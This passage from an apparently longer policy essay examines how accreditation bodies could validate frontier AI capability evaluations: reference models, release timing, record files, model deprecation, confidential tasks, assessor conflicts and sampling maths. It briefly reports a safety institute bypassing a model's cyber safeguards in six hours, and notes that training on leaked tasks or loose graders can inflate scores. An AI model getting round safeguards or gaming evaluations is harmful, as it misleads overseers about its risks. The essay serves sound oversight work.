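The same thing happens when a model solves nearly everything. A useful reference model therefore needs to score in the middle range on both versions. In the example, the latest model the evaluator tested had already solved 55 of the 60 old tasks, so it is poorly suited to linking the old version to the new one. Evaluators would do better to add harder tasks a few at a time, while their best reference model still fails a fair number of the old ones, than to wait until the suite is saturated and replace most of it.

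Reference models can also disappear or change. METR had to run two older models, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on its new tasks with its old software because their developer was about to withdraw them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions and differ from the figures at launch. It also advises against comparing its scores directly with those in most earlier system cards, because graders, datasets and policies change. When a developer updates a reference model under the same name, the model is like a reference soil whose pesticide content drifts. Evaluators can avoid both problems by storing and running open-weight models themselves, but the best of these may be too weak for the hardest tasks.

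OpenAI's handling of its alignment tests shows how a link can work. Nineteen days after it published the card, OpenAI noted that it had revised some of the tests. It added Astra's results on the revised versions in an appendix that also covers two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with Astra as the reference model.

### What to do when time runs out

Suppose the developer plans to release its model on Friday and the evaluator has finished everything except its comparison of scaffolds. The evaluator cannot yet issue an accredited report, because EA requires validation first. It has three options.

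It can give the developer an unaccredited report now and an accredited one later. The evaluator can argue that an early warning may still affect the release, when even a flawless measurement a month later would come too late. The developer also keeps its release date. The evaluator risks the developer liking the first score, publishing it and losing interest in the second, and the developer risks making a public claim that the second score contradicts. OpenAI has already had to correct published results, changing Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on 22 September because it had configured the original test wrongly.

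This arrangement works only if the evaluator has the right to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. According to Reuters, METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public, but evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need permission. Before anyone knows the score, the contract should therefore fix the date of the accredited report and the evaluator's right to publish it.

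The evaluator can also make a narrower claim. METR gave no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Such a claim may be all a developer needs to decide on a release, and the evaluator avoids publishing a figure that it might have to retract.

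Part of METR's conclusion rested on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. An accredited laboratory would struggle to present such a conclusion as an accredited opinion, because EA expects opinions to rest on the laboratory's results for the item it tested. The cyber evaluator could more safely report only the score on the 55 shared tasks with the old scaffold, if it has verified that this scaffold works properly with the new model. But a strong model would solve nearly all of those tasks, and the developer would learn only that it is at least as capable as the last one.

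The remaining option is to delay the release. The evaluator's best argument for delay is the case of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around the model's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, and released the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that no developer should make that decision alone, given what the models can now do.

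Developers answer that the depth of testing should depend on the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, says its members bring in outsiders when testing is most likely to produce useful results, and points out that repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer testing also ties up the developer's staff. Developers do sometimes slow down voluntarily. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI, did so after the model reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework.

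An evaluator will find it hard to justify delaying a release to finish linking its new suite to the old one, since it did not need the new model for that work and should have done it earlier. It has a much stronger case for delay if the first scores are close to the developer's own safety threshold and it has not finished elicitation, because a better scaffold could push the model over the threshold after its release. The contract could require the developer to wait for the accredited score if the unaccredited one falls within a set margin of the threshold, and otherwise allow it to release the model and publish the accredited report when it is ready.

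## Could assessors confirm afterwards that an AI evaluation was validated?

Suppose an assessor first opens the records of the revised suite eight months after the cyber evaluator delivers its accredited report. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the evaluator has probably revised the suite again. The assessor has to judge whether, before reporting any results, the evaluator had good evidence that its new method worked. The assessor does not have to prove that the score was right, just as an assessor at the soil laboratory does not have to take new samples from the orchard.

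An evaluator can preserve its evidence better than a chemist can in one respect, because a stored copy of a computer task does not change. Synlab's blood samples had probably degraded by the time Key tried to retest them. But the evaluator has to copy the task at the time, because it will keep editing the original.

### The file for each revision

For a revised AI suite, the file of records that UKAS asks for might contain the following.

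| Item in the file | What an assessor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Frozen copy of every task, with a full solution | Check that a person can solve the task as written |
| Exact version of the scaffold, instructions and budgets | See which set-up produced the score and which others the evaluator tried |
| Grading software, or the grading model's name and instructions | Run the grader again on old attempts |
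| Transcript of every attempt | Look for cheating, faulty tasks and refusals counted as failures |
| Name and version of the tested model, settings and dates of access | Establish which model the score belongs to |
| Results of reference models on the old and new suites | Repeat the calculation that links the two |
| Dated validation plan with its criteria | Check that the criteria came before the results |
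| Decision that the change was in scope, with reasons | Compare the reasons with the wording of the scope |
| Name of the person who signed, and the date | Check that management had authorised that person, and interview them |

With six attempts at each of 75 tasks, the file for one model would hold 450 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what the model did. An assessor can rerun the grader on these transcripts without access to the model. Doing so would expose a grader that counts every mention of the word "flag" as a success.

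Stored results also let an evaluator correct its statistics. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains an error in METR's curves that was corrected in March. The error was in the regularization, which keeps a fitted curve from reacting too strongly to a few results, so METR could recalculate its estimates from data it already had. Outsiders can recalculate them too, because METR publishes its raw data and analysis code and keeps the figures from its old and new suites side by side. An assessor would still have to judge the choices behind the calculation, because METR found many reasonable ways to fit the curve, most of which lower its recent time-horizon estimates.

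The evaluator has to keep the exact scaffold because the same model can score very differently in another. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, the model scored 12.8 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-sweep in one scaffold and 39.0 per cent in Google's own. The evaluator should also keep a copy of its graders that it can run itself. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation tool and the graders in it, so an evaluator that had built a grader there would need to run it elsewhere.

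Even a complete file gives weak evidence about elicitation, because an assessor can see which scaffolds the evaluator compared but not how the model would have performed with others.

### When the model is no longer available

Developers withdraw models quickly. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews.

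An assessor who arrives a year after an evaluation will therefore often be unable to run the model. The five newest models for which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (29 January 2026) gave both old and new estimates were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic has already retired Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. OpenAI will shut down o3 and GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and Anthropic plans to retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. By the first anniversary of METR's estimates, nobody will be able to run any of the five through the developers' standard interfaces. Some Claude models may remain available longer on Amazon's cloud service, which sets its own retirement dates.

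A model that is still available may no longer run in the same way. In October 2026 Anthropic removed three settings, including temperature, from the newest version of its interface. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, so an evaluator that had set it for the original runs could not repeat them exactly through the new version.

When the tested model is no longer available, an assessor can still examine the tasks, the graders and the link between suite versions by using an open-weight reference model that the evaluator has stored. The comparison of scaffolds depends on the tested model itself, so the assessor can check it only from the transcripts.

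The evaluator could reduce this problem by requiring the developer, in its contract, to keep the tested version available until the accreditation body has reviewed the file. Charnock and colleagues consider continued access to a model after a newer one replaces it important for independent replication. Developers will object to the expense. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic attributed its retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available. It has promised to preserve model weights (the numbers a model learned in training) for the long term, and hopes to make past models public again at some point. Anthropic could in principle load an old model for a few days to let somebody repeat part of a test. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown.

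Preserved weights are useful only if they belong to the version the evaluator tested, and a developer may have altered the model before release. The developer could give the evaluator a cryptographic hash of the tested version, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files do. The developer could later use the hash to show that the preserved model is the version tested, without handing the files to anyone.

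### Tasks that nobody may publish

Clause 6.1.3 of EA's requirements lets a laboratory keep its List private for a good reason, but this solves only a small part of an evaluator's confidentiality problem. The List describes activities, so the evaluator can publish an entry such as "autonomous cyber tasks, suite version 7" without revealing any tasks. The confidential details are in the validation file, which the assessor has to read.

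Evaluators keep tasks secret partly because some are hazardous, such as a working attack on industrial equipment. They also fear that a developer will train a model on leaked tasks, which would raise the model's score without making it more capable. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask companies not to view, keep or train on tasks without the evaluator's consent. They also suggest planting marker text in the tasks, which could later reveal whether a model had trained on them.

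Other industries have ways to show confidential material to visitors. Charnock and colleagues list on-site reading rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file a visitor opens. They had in mind evaluators visiting AI developers, but the same measures would also suit an assessor visiting an evaluator. The evaluator could not refuse access, because UKAS requires access to all relevant staff, locations and records. An evaluator should therefore not sign a contract with a developer that bars it from showing transcripts to the accreditation body.

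Validation would be harder to confirm for evaluations that use classified material. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues write in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that large-scale work with such material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible when the material is most sensitive. They also warn against exaggerating the problem, since many biological evaluations test ordinary skills such as troubleshooting a laboratory method. An accreditation body could probably assess most of the cyber suite under normal confidentiality. For classified tasks, it would need to use assessors with security clearance or leave the work to a government agency, as Cofrac leaves the most demanding security tests to ANSSI.

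The assessor's judgement matters more when an evaluator keeps its tasks secret, because the assessor may be the only outsider who can check whether the tasks are any good. By contrast, other chemists can read and criticise a published method for measuring pesticides.

### Who could judge the file?

An accreditation body that had never assessed an AI evaluator would have trouble finding someone who could tell a weak scaffold from a strong one. Thurnherr and colleagues note that much of the relevant expertise is in the private sector. Many of these experts work for developers or other evaluators, or hold shares in the companies whose models they would be discussing.

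Brundage and colleagues face the same difficulty with auditors. Excluding every expert who owns shares in an AI company could leave too few qualified people, but including them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest. They propose that the lead auditor hold no direct stake in the audited company. Recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical work under the lead auditor's direction, and everyone would disclose their holdings. They also want to train academics, including graduate students, to do audits part-time. An accreditation body could adapt this by pairing an experienced lead assessor with a hired specialist, much as French teams that assess security laboratories combine different kinds of knowledge. The body would have to check that the specialist did not work for a competing evaluator or for a developer that had received a bad score.

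An assessor who is competent in laboratory assessment but has no specialist knowledge can check whether the evaluator set its criteria before it had results, whether each task has a solution, and whether an authorised person signed. Judging whether the evaluator tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability is harder and requires a technical expert.

The accreditation body could test its assessors before relying on them. It might plant three faults in a practice file and count how many an assessor finds, or have two assessors read the same file separately and compare their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

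### When the evaluator approves its own changes

Under a flexible scope, the evaluator itself decides whether a change is in scope and whether the validation is good enough. It may have to decide two days before a developer's release, under a contract the developer is paying for. EA's flexible-scope requirements do not include approval by a second person.

An evaluator in that position could please its client without falsifying anything. A developer generally hopes for a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and skipping a day's work on elicitation saves time and is likely to lower the score. The soil laboratory has a similar temptation when a weak solvent extracts less of a pesticide than the soil contains, but a sample spiked with a known amount would show how much the method had missed. That check is not available for a new model, because nobody can add a known amount of hacking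 ability to it.

Thurnherr and colleagues warn that evaluators who need repeat business from AI companies have a reason to give favourable assessments. Brundage and colleagues point out that a fee that does not depend on the result solves only part of this problem, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access. Rules in other industries treat a firm's independence as threatened when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could easily stay below such a limit, because they have few potential clients. Evaluators can also be biased towards unfavourable assessments, since one known for discovering dangers may gain attention from a high score.

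Existing rules give an assessor some evidence to examine. UKAS requires laboratories with flexible scopes to include risks to their independence in regular risk assessments and to audit the approval process internally. AEF-1, a standard from an evaluators' association called the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

An accreditation body could require that the person who signs the decision does not work on the contract with that developer, and signs before the new model produces its first score on the revised suite. Both conditions are easy to check. For the second, the assessor can compare the signature date with the transcript dates. The evaluator should also keep a record of changes that it rejected or judged to be out of scope.

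### How many revisions should assessors read?

The following example is hypothetical. An evaluator has made 24 revisions since the last visit and validated 3 of them badly. The assessor picks n files at random and recognises a bad validation whenever one is in the sample. The probability of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (24 − n)(23 − n)(22 − n) / (24 × 23 × 22)

| Files reviewed | Probability of finding at least one bad validation |
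|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 15 | 96% |
| 24 | 100% |

If the assessor needs half a day for each file, checking 5 files takes two and a half days and checking 15 takes seven and a half. A sample of 5 has about an even chance of finding a badly validated revision. If the evaluator had validated only one revision badly, the chance of finding it would be 21 per cent with a sample of 5 and 42 per cent with a sample of 10.

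These figures assume a perfect assessor. An assessor who recognises only half of the bad validations and reads 10 files has a 51 per cent chance of catching at least one, which is no better than a perfect assessor who reads 5. An accreditation body that is short of expertise would therefore need much longer visits to make up for it.

Choosing files by risk helps if the assessor knows where the risk lies. Suppose that 8 of the revisions changed the scaffold or the scoring, and the other 16 only replaced tasks. If all three bad validations are among the 8, an assessor who reads 5 of those 8 will find at least one 98 per cent of the time. If they are all among the 16, the assessor will find none. The assessor would largely depend on the evaluator's own descriptions to sort the revisions, and the evaluator might describe a change of grader as minor. The assessor could instead read 4 of the risky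 files and 1 of the others, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one bad validation would then be 93 per cent if all three are in the risky group and 19 per cent if they are all in the other.

An assessor who finds one bad validation should change the plan for the visit and has reason to read every file, because the same person may have approved several revisions in the same way.

### How often should they visit?

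Twenty-four revisions a year is plausible. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October 2026 and replaced it with Gemini 4 Neon in November. Neon was the fourth model in its family in roughly seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, which is about one every 16 days. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, said Google was continuing to accelerate its releases. An evaluator that revised its suite for every Google model at that pace would make about 23 revisions a year.

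Most evaluators would revise less often for a single developer, and METR skips some releases because it lacks the capacity to test them. But an evaluator with several clients could quickly reach 24 revisions. The pace also varies a good deal. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in September that Google had still not released the flagship model it had promised for June.

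More frequent visits would mainly shorten the time a bad score goes unchallenged. If bad validations were spread evenly over the year, one would stand for an average of six months with annual visits and two months with visits every four months. The chance of finding at least one bad validation depends on how many files the assessors read. Reading 15 files gives a 96 per cent chance, whether they read them all at once or 5 at each of three visits, provided that every revision is equally likely to be the bad one.

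Since releases are irregular, it would make more sense to schedule file reviews by number of revisions than by months, for example after every eighth revision. Existing rules allow this. EA tells accreditation bodies to plan assessments according to the "risk, complexity and changeability of the scope". UKAS agrees on any extra visits with the laboratory before it grants the flexible scope, and can ask for records between visits, so assessors could do much of the reading remotely.

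### What stricter controls would cost

An accreditation body could add controls to the ordinary visits. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Control | What it would add | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of each revision before use | The accreditation body can choose risky revisions early | An hour if the evaluator need not wait for an answer, days if it must |
| Review of the first three revisions before use | Corrects misunderstandings about the scope | About a week for each of the three, then nothing |
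| One-year terms | Forces a regular fresh look at the evaluator | No delay to a revision, but several weeks of staff time each year |
| Assessors rerun a sample | Tests the file itself | None before release if assessors do it afterwards |
| Evaluators exchange tasks | Finds unclear instructions and scoring errors | About a week each quarter, between releases |

Giving notice is worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, but only if somebody reads the notice. Requiring the evaluator to wait for a reply would bring back the delay of a fixed scope, which would be too long for an evaluator with one week of access to a model. Waiting might be justified for a change to the scoring, because the evaluator can usually prepare that before the model arrives.

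Reviewing the first few revisions in advance would catch an evaluator that had misunderstood its scope, but it would reveal less about how the evaluator works when no assessor is about to check. A one-year term like Singapore's keeps requiring renewal indefinitely, but it adds little unless the renewal includes reading files. If the renewal were late in the week of a major release, the evaluator would be unable to issue an accredited report.

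Rerunning part of a suite gives the most direct evidence. Assessors could rerun ten of the 75 tasks on a stored open-weight model, with six attempts each, for a total of 60 runs. If the tasks break or the scores differ from the original ones by more than chance allows, the file is incomplete or wrong. The assessors would need to operate the evaluator's scaffold, and the rerun could not show whether the evaluator had elicited the newest model's full ability.

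In a task exchange, two evaluators would each run some of the other's tasks on the same reference model and compare scores. Each would learn things it had overlooked about its own suite. But evaluators compete for the same clients, and they would be least willing to share their most hazardous tasks. Two evaluators that used the same scaffold might also get the same wrong score.

### Accreditation beside the proposals for AI audits

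Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to check AI developers as a whole, including their security, decisions and the models they use only internally. They define four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves over several months, which costs perhaps $1 million or more. The two highest levels would need continuous access and are not yet feasible. Having an assessor spend seven and a half days reading 15 files would cost far less than either of the first two levels.

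Accreditation examines the evaluator, not the developer, so it could support such audits but not replace them. The proposal calls for accredited evaluators from the second level upwards. It suggests a new accreditation programme with special endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity, but doesn't discuss flexible scopes.

The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees financial auditors of listed companies in the United States. It could fine auditors, withdraw their credentials and have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. UKAS can suspend or withdraw a flexible scope, but its policy does not mention fines or having a laboratory's work independently repeated. A body with these powers would deter corner-cutting more strongly, but it would probably need new laws, whereas national accreditation bodies already exist. Staff of METR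 and Apollo Research, which such a body might oversee, are among the proposal's many contributors.

The greater difference is that flexible-scope accreditation continues through every revision unless an assessor finds a fault, whereas Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that list the conditions they depend on and are flagged or downgraded when one of those conditions changes materially. They concede that there is no agreement yet on what counts as a material change in AI, a problem similar to deciding whether a revision is in scope.

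They also match the timing of checks to how fast each thing changes, reviewing an organisation's governance periodically and adding reviews after events such as a release. An accreditation body could do something similar under its existing powers by assessing the evaluator's process at scheduled visits, asking for the file within a month whenever the evaluator changes its scoring or scaffold, and leaving routine task replacements to the random sample.
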